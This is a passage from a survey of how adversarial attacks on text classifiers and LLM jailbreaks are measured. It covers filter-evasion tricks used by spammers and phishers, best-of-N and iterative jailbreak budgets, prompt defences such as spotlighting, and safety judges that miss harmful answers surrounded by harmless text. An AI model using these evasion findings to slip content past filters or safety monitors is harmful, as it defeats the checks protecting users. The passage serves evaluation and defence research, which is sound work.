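The search makes these weaknesses worse because it keeps only the texts that pass the filter and also change the model's label. Suppose 1,000 altered texts pass a filter, of which 950 are valid and 50 have their meaning reversed. A robust model might mislabel 10 of the valid texts and correctly change its answer on 40 of the reversed ones. Of the attack's 50 apparent successes, 40 would then be texts the filter should have rejected. If a weaker model mislabeled 285 of the valid texts, the same 40 would make up only about 12% of the successes. An attack's reported successes are therefore less reliable when the model is more robust.

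An automatic score may have overstated how well BeamAttack preserves meaning in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025). On a fact-checking dataset, the attack fooled an adversarially trained RoBERTa model almost every time, and the altered texts averaged 0.84 out of 1 for keeping their meaning. Human judges read a sample of altered texts, almost all from the attack on that model, and found that 7% kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Fazla and colleagues suspect that words substituted by the masked language model caused most of the changes in meaning, and that deleting words caused much of the nonsense.

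There is also evidence that the filters are of some use. At any given threshold, Morris's ordinary attack fooled classifiers more than twice as often as his antonym attack fooled the filter, and he concluded that most published examples may be real errors by the classifier. But the antonym attack was harder because it had to change at least three words, so the ratio doesn't show what share of an ordinary attack's successes is valid.

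Large language models can compare two texts directly, and researchers have begun using them to filter altered texts and suggest replacement words. *LBA* (2026) used both human readers and GPT-4o, now an old model, to check the texts from a new attack. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) proposes having such models choose the replacement words. Using these models may well work better than relying on cosine similarity. However, *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) points out that adversarial texts are unlike normal writing, so the judging model may have seen few of them in training. Testers would still need to compare its judgments with people's.

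### What survives stricter filters

Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's filters until people accepted the results. They first asked crowdworkers about pairs of words and raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9. They then generated texts at five thresholds for sentence similarity and chose 0.98, where judges on average agreed that the meaning survived. They used a different sentence encoder from TextFooler's, so the two sentence thresholds aren't directly comparable. They also added LanguageTool to reject texts with new grammatical errors.

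The meaning scores rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on short film reviews. Judges could now spot the altered film reviews only 58.8% of the time. The table shows the percentage of attacks on BERT that succeeded, including when the researchers removed one of the new filters.

| Reviews | Original TextFooler | All strict filters | No word threshold | No sentence threshold | No grammar check |
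|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 | 22.9 | 5.8 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 28.7 | 11.6 |

The word threshold mattered most. Without it, the attack on IMDB reviews did slightly better than the original TextFooler, even with the sentence threshold still at 0.98. Changing one word barely alters the vector for a long review, which is probably why the sentence threshold had so little effect there. BAE is further evidence that the word threshold matters more, because it has one of the strictest sentence thresholds but no word threshold, and it produces some of the least valid texts.

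In a random sample of ten film reviews, TextFooler changed BERT's classification of nine, and the strict version changed one. The strict version replaced "clever bits" with "clever traits", and BERT got the review wrong although its meaning had hardly changed. Many of TextFooler's other successes depended on swaps that altered the meaning, such as "pompous" for "powerful".

The strict version probably misses some real errors too. Hauser and colleagues object that it sets each threshold where judges agree on average, and so discards every valid swap that scores lower. In the same sample, the strict filters rejected TextFooler's change of "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which seems a fair test.

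Hauser and colleagues therefore tried thresholds in between. They also compared each version with the original text instead of the previous version, which stopped the drift in meaning that TextFooler allows. Both cosines in the table are minimums, and the sentence cosine is computed with TextFooler's encoder.

| Word cosine | Sentence cosine | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
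| 0.5 | 0.88, against the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, against the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, against the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, against the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Stopping the drift alone cut TextFooler's success rate on AG News by 60 percentage points. Some of the remaining success comes from replacement words that are rare in the training data. The median word that the original TextFooler replaced appeared 736 times in the AG News training data, and the median replacement appeared 18 times. When Hauser and colleagues also trained BERT on randomly chosen substitutes, the rates in the second row fell to 16.1% and 13.7%.

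BERT is therefore vulnerable to synonym swaps, but on this evidence an attack success rate of 5% to 25% is more believable than 90%. No threshold gives the true figure, because one strict enough to exclude the bad swaps also excludes some good ones. The range also applies only to attacks that replace one word at a time, and Morris and colleagues left open how robust BERT is to paraphrases that strictly preserve meaning.

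## Whether the tests resemble real attackers

Even a valid adversarial example may be one that no real attacker would produce. TextFooler makes many queries to get one short film review mislabelled, and it is hard to see who would gain from that. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that most researchers present such attacks as security threats but test them in ways that have little to do with security.

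### Four purposes for adversarial texts

Chen and colleagues distinguish four uses of adversarial texts:

- Security: finding out how someone could get harmful content past a filter.
- Evaluation: measuring how well a model copes with the varied texts that ordinary users write.
- Explanation: working out what a model's decisions depend on.
- Training data: making a model more accurate or robust by training it on altered texts.

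A test that suits one purpose may be wrong for another. Someone training a model on altered texts wants them to be well written and close to the originals, but an attacker trying to get an insult past a filter needs people to understand the insult and may not care how much the rest of the message changes.

The survey in the paper lists eleven earlier attacks. Their designers all tested them on sentiment analysis, and only three also used fake news or hate speech. Chen and colleagues also object to four common assumptions about the attacker:

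- Most attacks need the model's confidence scores or gradients, but a person posting on a website learns only whether the post got through.
- Many attacks send hundreds of queries for each text.
- Many rely on a synonym database or a second language model, which most people who post abuse don't have.
- Most limit themselves to changes that are small or hard to notice.

For security research, they would rank fooling the filter, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries above making small changes and writing fluently.

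Chen and colleagues accept that an owner testing a model has full access to it, and say the owner should use the weights. By this reasoning, nobody has a reason to use score-based attacks such as TextFooler, because outsiders lack the scores and owners can do better with gradients. That goes too far, because some filters do give out scores. Two of the online spam-detection services tested in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) return a whole-number score for each message, one from 0 to 10 and the other from 0 to 6. Even such coarse scores would help an attacker more than a plain yes or no.

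### Whether changes must be hard to notice

The fourth assumption is the most disputed. Zhang and colleagues argued almost the opposite in 2019, that misspellings are too easy to spot to threaten a real system and are acceptable only for making a model more robust. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still said that changes must be imperceptible.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had already looked for real attackers who need their changes to be invisible. They wrote mainly about images, but their five kinds of constraint on attackers also apply to text.

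| Constraint on the attacker | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, with changes nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped to evade copyright detection |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to people | A command to a voice assistant, hidden in an innocent-sounding advertisement |
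| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain kind of content | Spam |
| No constraint | Anything | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Gilmer and colleagues found cases where a less noticeable change would help the attacker, but none where it had to be undetectable.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" says that researchers who claim a security motive should state what the attacker wants, knows and can submit, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. It says they should also base these rules on at least one real system. One of its good examples is a spam filter that Sculley and colleagues designed to handle the deliberate misspellings spammers were using at the time.

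Most tests give the attacker a text to alter, but a spammer can also write a new message, or send many different messages and hope that the filter misses some. If the filter misses 1% of unaltered spam, a spammer who sends a hundred different messages can expect about one to get through without any attack. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this becomes easier if a defence lowers the filter's accuracy on unaltered text.

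How visibly an attacker can alter a text seems to depend mostly on who will read it. Someone who shares an insult with like-minded people can misspell it freely, but a fraudster has to convince a stranger. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) studied coded spellings and expressions in 700 examples of COVID-19 misinformation, with five levels of disguise, and found that heavier disguise made the examples harder to detect but also harder to understand. The experiments used seven language models and no human readers, so the point at which people stop understanding is still unknown.

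### Advbench and ROCKET

Chen and colleagues assembled Advbench to test attacks on tasks where security matters. It is unrelated to AdvBench, a later list of harmful requests. Chen's benchmark has two datasets for each of five tasks: detecting unreliable news, fake reviews, toxic posts, spam email and sensitive information. The attacks targeted BERT, which classified between 92.1% and 99.7% of the unaltered texts correctly, depending on the dataset. The attacks could use only the model's final answers.

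Not every dataset involves a plausible attacker. The news dataset SATNews takes its "unreliable" articles from 14 self-declared satire websites, and the writers for these sites have little reason to evade a filter.

Chen and colleagues also built a simple attack, ROCKET, to imitate what ordinary people do. It makes visible spelling changes and adds harmless, unrelated words. It needs no synonym list or second model. They based its rules on real posts, advice from practitioners, earlier papers, reports from competitions and their own intuition. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent for ROCKET and three of the older attacks. The DeepWordBug figures come from the stronger of the two settings they tried.

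| Dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL (hateful and offensive tweets) | 10.4 | 56.8 | 85.4 | 72.4 |
| Jigsaw2018 (toxic comments) | 12.5 | 40.4 | 57.6 | 64.2 |
| CGFake (computer-generated reviews) | 18.2 | 94.6 | 68.8 | 97.2 |
| Amazon-LB (unverified reviews) | 9.0 | 43.0 | 12.4 | 38.7 |
| EDENCE (sensitive information) | 23.9 | 90.3 | 79.9 | 84.5 |
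| FAS (sensitive information) | 17.4 | 92.4 | 77.6 | 82.0 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 0.4 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| SATNews (satirical news) | 2.9 | 30.6 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Enron (spam) | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

On HSOL, ROCKET needed an average of 18.5 queries per text, compared with 78 for TextFooler and 139 for BERT-Attack. But BERT-Attack had a higher success rate than ROCKET on five of the ten datasets, and DeepWordBug did better than ROCKET on HSOL with about 22 queries. DeepWordBug was four years old by then, so attackers could already use typos against these filters with few queries.

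ROCKET's advantage is clearer when the altered texts must also keep their harmful meaning. Three annotators rated samples from 0 to 2 for how well they did this. On toxic posts, ROCKET scored 1.98, DeepWordBug 1.03, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. So DeepWordBug's 85.4% on HSOL probably includes many posts that were no longer clearly abusive. On fake reviews, DeepWordBug scored 2.00, ROCKET 1.78 and BERT-Attack 0.45, which undermines BERT-Attack's lead on Amazon-LB. Nobody rated the texts for the other three tasks, where BERT-Attack had its other four wins.

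The comparison also puts TextFooler at a disadvantage, because it can't rank words properly without confidence scores. Its 10.4% shows how badly it does without the information it was designed to use, so the result isn't evidence that typos are better than synonyms in general. Maheshwary and colleagues had published a word-level attack for the decision-based setting in 2021, which Chen and colleagues include in their survey but not in their experiments.

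ROCKET isn't entirely realistic either. On HSOL, a dataset of tweets, its altered texts differed from the originals by an average of 1,083 character edits, mostly because it added words. The average for BERT-Attack was 22. An ordinary Twitter account could post at most 280 characters at a time, so most of ROCKET's altered tweets would have been far too long to post.

Chen and colleagues were surprised that ROCKET's altered toxic posts were more predictable to a language model than the originals. They suspect that such models were trained on a lot of informal text that resembles ROCKET's output. But the padding may also explain the result, since repeating a word many times would make almost any text easier to predict.

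Almost every attack failed on spam, the most familiar of the five tasks. The best result was ROCKET's 6.5% on Enron. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of scores and to distinctive features of the tasks, on which BERT was already very accurate. They acknowledge that testing only one victim model is a limitation. With a different model, the attacks might have ranked differently or succeeded more often on spam.

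### A defence against swapped words

An appendix to the same paper reports a test of a 2021 defence by Mozes and colleagues, which looks for words an attacker may have swapped in. The defence compares how often a word and its possible replacements appear in the training data, and tries to restore the original text. On HSOL, it restored 85.0% of TextFooler's successful examples, 17.0% of BERT-Attack's, 12.8% of ROCKET's and 0.9% of DeepWordBug's.

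Chen and colleagues conclude that DeepWordBug and ROCKET consistently do better against the defence than word-level attacks. That is mostly true, but on CGFake the word-level BERT-Attack did slightly better than ROCKET: the defence restored 0.1% of its examples and 0.3% of ROCKET's. More importantly, there is no particular reason to expect a defence designed for swapped words to work against typos. Testing the attacks against a spelling corrector, such as Pruthi and colleagues', would have been more informative.

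ROCKET's padding might also be easy to counter, since it adds the same word to every text in a task. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender who has seen the output of a fixed procedure can train a model on it. A spammer who used such padding would have to keep changing it. An experiment in which the attacker moves once and the defender never responds omits this back-and-forth.

### What real attackers do

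There is little direct evidence about attackers, but most of it suggests that they use simple methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then got data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

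The sample contains only pages the system was unsure about, so it would miss a sophisticated attack that made the system confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

They also describe Facebook's spam detection system, which has several layers that each combine machine learning with other methods. The outer layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including ones that rely on many queries. The system combines information from several layers and doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which message triggered a block or why. Advbench gives the attacker an immediate answer to every query, which may make attacks easier than they would be in practice.

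Counting queries also leaves out the attacker's own time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences and found three that gave a cost in dollars and none that counted human effort.

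Real phishing emails give a more detailed picture. Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, examined 386 emails that people had reported to a French organisation in 2024. They counted ten ways of hiding content from filters, including these:

| Method | Share of emails |
|---|---|
| Putting the main message in an image | 47.0% |
| Encoding parts of the email in another format | 31.2% |
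| Hiding ordinary text that the reader cannot see | 15.3% |
| Splitting words with invisible formatting code | 4.2% |
| Using look-alike characters from other alphabets | 0.3% (one email) |

Nearly half the emails avoided text analysis by putting the message in a picture, which no test of a text classifier would reproduce. The hidden text, often copied from news articles or Wikipedia, was apparently meant to make the whole message look harmless, like ROCKET's added words. But these attackers kept the reader from seeing it, which supports Chen and colleagues' concession that appearance matters when the reader is also the target.

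The study by Dalmiere and colleagues can't show whether phishers use synonyms. They looked for odd characters, faulty structure and differences between an email's code and its appearance, and a well-chosen synonym produces none of these. The emails also came from people who had recognised them as suspicious, so the most convincing ones may be missing.

Some of these tricks are old. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, an early paper on spam as a data mining problem, described spammers who put punctuation or formatting code inside words and who found a way around each new filter.

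Researchers have collected changes that people actually make on social media. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, extracted more than 600,000 altered spellings from online texts and used them to build an attack. They report that it balances success, meaning and stealth better than earlier character-level attacks. Ye and Le (2023), in *NoisyHate*, built a test set from toxic words that real users had altered, and found that these still fooled BERT, RoBERTa and Perspective API, an online service for detecting toxic comments. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) identified 21 methods that users had applied to toxic images to get them past moderation.

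Spellings that people have actually written are better evidence than rules invented by researchers. But *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of more than two million human-written words and spellings, notes that people change spellings for various reasons. Someone who stretches or shortens a word may only be joking, so a large collection of unusual spellings doesn't measure how often people try to evade a filter.

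### Whether training on unrealistic attacks helps

Unrealistic attacks could still be useful if training on them protected a model from realistic ones. They are usually much faster to run, so a defender could produce more training data. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested this on text, network traffic and malicious software.

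For text, they counted TextFooler as realistic and DeepWordBug as unrealistic, nearly the reverse of Chen and colleagues' view. They based this on Morris and colleagues' four constraints and on a check with LanguageTool, which filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and 7.3% of TextFooler's. They then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on examples from one attack or the other. The table shows the percentage of texts attacked by TextFooler that the model still classified correctly.

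| Texts | No adversarial training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive-language tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| AG News | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |

Training on typos gave some protection against synonyms, but much less than training on synonyms did. Quadrupling the number of typo examples didn't close the gap. Results for the other tasks were more extreme. In detecting traffic from hijacked computers, training on unrealistic examples worked as well as training on realistic ones, and both stopped every attack. In detecting malicious software, training on unrealistic examples raised accuracy under a realistic attack only from 76.3% to 76.8%, while training on that attack raised it to 95.2%. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that unrealistic examples helped when they changed the model's internal representation of an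 input in about the same direction and by about the same amount as realistic ones did.

It is doubtful whether TextFooler's altered texts are "realistic". A year later, in the survey by three of the same researchers, readers suspected that a computer had altered most of them. If typos are the more realistic attack, as evidence from social media suggests, it is more useful to know whether training on synonyms protects against typos. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' experiment suggests that it doesn't. A one-character attack succeeded about as often after training against a word-level attack as before.

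Salman and colleagues tested spam filters under more realistic conditions. They sent text messages from a newly registered SIM card to phones with spam-filtering apps, and also tested online services and publicly available models. They used only alterations that survived delivery over a real phone network. Every system missed more than 5% of ordinary spam and did worse on the altered messages. So the filters people use may be unsafe even though most attacks on Advbench's spam emails failed.

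When the researchers trained their own models on some attacks and tested them on others, the protection carried over almost completely to similar changes, but much less to changes in the underlying character codes, such as look-alike letters. Only one of the 386 phishing emails contained look-alike letters, so this weakness may matter less in practice than its size suggests, though spammers could start using them if filters stopped the easier tricks.

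Salman and colleagues got better protection by combining several different models and blocking a message even if only a minority of them flagged it. This also blocks more legitimate messages, so they recommend blocking more cautiously in traffic that includes bank notices and one-time passwords than in traffic that is mostly advertising.

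## How success is counted

The same answers from the same model can earn a high score or a very low one, depending on how the tester counts them. Suppose a tester writes 100 variants of every text in a test set, and the model gets 3% of the variants wrong. Its average-case score, the share of variants it handles correctly, is 97%. The worst-case score counts a text as passed only if the model gets all 100 of its variants right. If the errors are independent, so that an error on one variant makes an error on another no more likely, the worst-case score is

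0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%.

Both scores are correct, and RobTest reports both. The average-case score predicts how often the model will be right for people who write the way the variants do and aren't trying to cause an error. The worst-case score estimates how often the model would resist someone who can try all 100 variants and needs only one to work. The worst-case score also depends on the number of variants. The same model would score 74% with 10 variants instead of 100, so worst-case scores aren't comparable between tests with different numbers of variants.

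Errors are rarely independent. A model that averages 97% across all variants can have a worst-case score of 97%, if it gets every variant of the same 3% of texts wrong, or zero, if it gets 3% of the variants of every text wrong. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* gives evidence that errors cluster. A detector trained on three models could pick out the texts that were easiest to attack on a fourth. But the easiest texts mostly differed from one attack to another, so the clustering depends on the attack as well as the text.

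### Consistency without an attacker

The gap between the two kinds of score also appears when nobody is attacking the model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as names or layout but need the same skill. At least three out of four people had solved each original.

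Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. If a model gets c of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Five correct answers out of six give a single-try score of 83%, but a chance of only 5/15, or 33%, of four correct answers in a row. Multiplying the chances for the four questions gives the family's score.

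The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict score. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and 29.4 points on the strict score.

If errors had been independent across the 16 tries, scores would have dropped much further. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try, so its strict score would have been 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, but it was 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 would have fallen from 91.2% to 23%, but it scored 63.0%. A model that gets a question wrong once often gets it wrong every time, so repeating the question reveals fewer new failures than it would if errors were independent.

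Errors on close variants of a question were much nearer to independent. Gemini 4 Carbon had, on average, a 93.8% chance of answering a question correctly four times in a row. If its errors on the four variants in a family were independent, it would score 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, on families. It actually scored 80.5%. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failures had them on only one question. A tester who tries a single wording will therefore miss many failures, even after running it several times.

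These results measure consistency, not how the models would do against an attacker, because nobody searched for wordings that would fool the model under test. They also don't show how often models fail on everyday questions, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong while they were writing the test. More than half the questions include an image, and visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers. People working without tools also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the originals right on one try, but Kelly and colleagues didn't test them on repeats or variants.

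### How many tries the attacker gets

An attacker usually needs only one success, so extra tries help the attacker as much as they hurt a model that has to be right every time. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries, although the attack itself is no better.

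Here too, independence is a poor assumption. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each harmful request its own unknown probability of success. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time against each of two models. If every request to the first model has a 10% chance, ten tries raise the success rate to 65%. If the second model always answers the same tenth of the requests and never answers the rest, the rate stays at 10% after ten tries. A test with one try per request would show a rate of about 10% for both models.

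A tester can also require every try to succeed, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) does to measure how dependable an attack is. If each try has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 99.9%, but the chance that all ten succeed is only 0.1%. The first figure is the one that matters to someone who wants one set of dangerous instructions.

Papers on jailbreaks often compare the best of many tries with a single try. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken such mismatches to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Doctors would reject that comparison because the periods differ.

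Nguyen and colleagues showed that changing the budgets of two jailbreaks can reverse their ranking. They tested both on Vicuna, an older open model. One rewrites the request repeatedly, and the other, DeepInception, hides it in layers of fiction. At first the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one, and the rewriting attack led by 32 points. When both could collect at most five, it trailed by 50 points. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

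Attacks judged on the same number of responses can also differ in effort. In the same study, an attack called GCG used the model's gradients to search for a string of characters to add to the request. It tried 512 candidates at each of 250 steps, or 128,000 in all, to produce the one response that was counted. Limits on queries can also affect results in tests of classifiers, and may partly explain why Gupta and colleagues found some defences much weaker than Li and colleagues had.

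### Ten attempts instead of one

A study from November 2026 measured the effect of extra attempts on defences for chatbots. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, without a defence and with three defences that require no training:

- The self-reminder adds a note after the user's message telling the model to decline harmful requests.
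- Spotlighting puts markers around the message and tells the model to treat everything inside them as data.
- The layered defence does both, then has the model reread its own answer in a separate context and replaces the answer with a refusal if the model finds it harmful.

The harmful requests were 300 behaviours from HarmBench, a standard collection. In the static test, each model received one prewritten prompt per behaviour. In the other test, a third model, Mistral-7B, wrote the prompts. After each failed attempt, it received the reply and the result, then tried again, up to ten times. The same classifier judged success in both tests. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

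| Defence | Qwen, one fixed prompt | Qwen, up to ten attempts | Llama, one fixed prompt | Llama, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Self-reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Layered | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

Attack success rose by 8 to 40 points when the attacker could try again. On Llama, the self-reminder and spotlighting did not differ significantly in the static test, but when the attacker had ten attempts, spotlighting let through nearly twice as many attacks. Someone choosing between them from the static results could easily have picked the worse one.

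The attacker gained more from the extra attempts than from reading the replies. On a sample of 100 behaviours, Bayoumi and colleagues hid Qwen's replies and told the attacker only that its attempt had failed. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded on 70 behaviours, compared with 72 when it could read the replies. Against the layered defence, it succeeded on 41, compared with 48. When they repeated the original attack with a new random seed, the totals stayed at 72 and 48, but about a quarter of the behaviours changed outcome. The list of requests that broke a model is therefore much less stable than the overall success rate.

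Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that static tests overstate the protection these defences give. That conclusion depends partly on how one measures protection, because attacks on the undefended models also succeeded more often with ten attempts than in the static test. On Qwen, the share of successful attacks that the layered defence prevented fell from 71% in the static test to 39% with ten attempts. On Llama, it fell much less, from 82% to 75%. The absolute risk rose on both models. Ten attempts by a small model are also a modest attack, and stronger attackers have broken twelve published defences.

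### Deciding whether an answer counts

Somebody has to decide whether a chatbot's free-text answer fulfils a harmful request, whereas a classifier's label is either right or wrong. The simplest method searches the answer for phrases such as "I cannot help" and counts a success if it finds none. This is quick, but it also counts nonsense, evasions and answers to a different question as successes.

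Nguyen and colleagues compared the refusal-phrase method with a judge model, Qwen3-30B, which scored each answer for refusal, specificity and how convincing it was. They translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to three models. The attack had the highest success rate of the eight attacks tested when measured by refusal phrases (96.0%), but the lowest when measured by the judge model's scores (2.7%). They also read 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

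The choice of counting method mattered just as much when no attack was used. Llama 2, a model from 2023, refused all 50 requests when asked once. Each request was then repeated 100 times in the original words. When any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, all 50 requests succeeded at least once. When a judge model decided, only half did. Llama 2 therefore seems to be vulnerable to repeated asking, but the measured extent depends heavily on how success is counted.

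Judge models also miss some harmful answers and flag some harmless ones. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four judges on 100 answers that people had labelled, half of them harmful. They then had a language model rewrite the answers as stories, which left the human labels unchanged. In another test, they added harmless text before and after the harmful text.

| Judge | False alarms | Harmful answers missed | Missed when rewritten as a story | Missed with harmless text around them |
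|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's Llama 2 judge | 22% | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate judge of the original answers, but it missed every harmful answer that was surrounded by harmless text. A model that added such text to all its harmful answers would get a perfect safety score from this judge. The sample is small, so each harmful answer counts for two percentage points, but a rise in the share missed from 2% to 100% is far too large to be chance.

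### Correcting for a judge's errors

If the tester knows a judge's error rates, simple arithmetic can correct the score. Let t be the true success rate, s the share of real successes the judge catches, and f the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. The judge will then report

r = s × t + f × (1 − t).

Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time, and the judge correctly identifies 90% of the successes but counts 10% of the failures as successes. The measured success rate is then 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.14, or 14%. Only 4.5 of those 14 percentage points come from real successes. Even if the attack never succeeded, the measured rate would be 10%.

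Solving the equation for t gives the correction:

t = (r − f) / (s − f) = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05.

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct for errors in medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judge models and add a confidence interval. The tester must estimate s and f from a sample of the same kind of answers, labelled by people. In one of their examples, the judge catches 90% of the positives and wrongly flags 30% of the negatives, and the tester needs about 200 labelled answers to get the interval below ten percentage points.

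The correction can mislead if the judge's error rates differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the effect of estimating those rates once and reusing them. Suppose the judge above raises false alarms on only 4% of failed attacks on a second model, perhaps because that model refuses more plainly, and that attacks on this model really succeed 8% of the time. The judge's reported success rate is 0.90 × 0.08 + 0.04 × 0.92, or 10.9%. Correcting this with the first model's error rates gives (0.109 − 0.10) / 0.80, or about 1%. The second model now looks much safer than the first, although attacks on it succeed more often. Fiedler found a similar reversal in real data on how accurately two models answered exam questions.

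The formula is also unreliable when the judge does little better than guessing, because its denominator, s − f, is then close to zero. A judge that is right 55% of the time on an even mix of successes and failures has an s − f of 0.10, so any error in r or f becomes ten times as large.

Some judges may be only about as accurate as guessing on the output of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four judges against 6,642 human labels of four models' answers to harmful requests, under five kinds of attack. On samples split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, many combinations of judge, model and attack had close to 50% accuracy. HarmBench's judge correctly labelled 45% of Llama 3.1's answers to unaltered requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. But people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which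 are easy to judge, so the same judges would do better on a model's full output.

### False alarms over many attempts

False alarms inflate the attacker's measured success rate more when the attacker has many attempts, because the test usually stops at the first answer the judge flags. If a judge raises false alarms on 10% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of requests within ten attempts. The tester can't correct for this using only the judge's error rates on single answers. Nguyen and colleagues note that a check of the judge has to cover the whole procedure, including how answers are selected.

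"A Coin Flip for Safety" shows how a judge's errors can inflate the success rate of Best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to the letters of a request and can try up to 10,000 times. In one comparison on a small Gemma model, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks by the judge's count, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that people also found harmful. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

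This problem may also affect the study of ten attempts. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that the classifier's errors don't affect their comparisons, because the same classifier scored every condition. But the classifier had one chance per behaviour to wrongly score an answer as successful in the static test, and up to ten in the repeated test. A false-alarm rate of 1% per answer could add almost ten percentage points over ten attempts, which is more than the layered defence's rise on Llama. The real effect is probably smaller, because plain refusals would rarely cause false alarms, and it could hardly explain rises of 35 or 40 points. Having people read a sample of the answers scored as successful would show how common false alarms were.

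### Counting the cost of a defence

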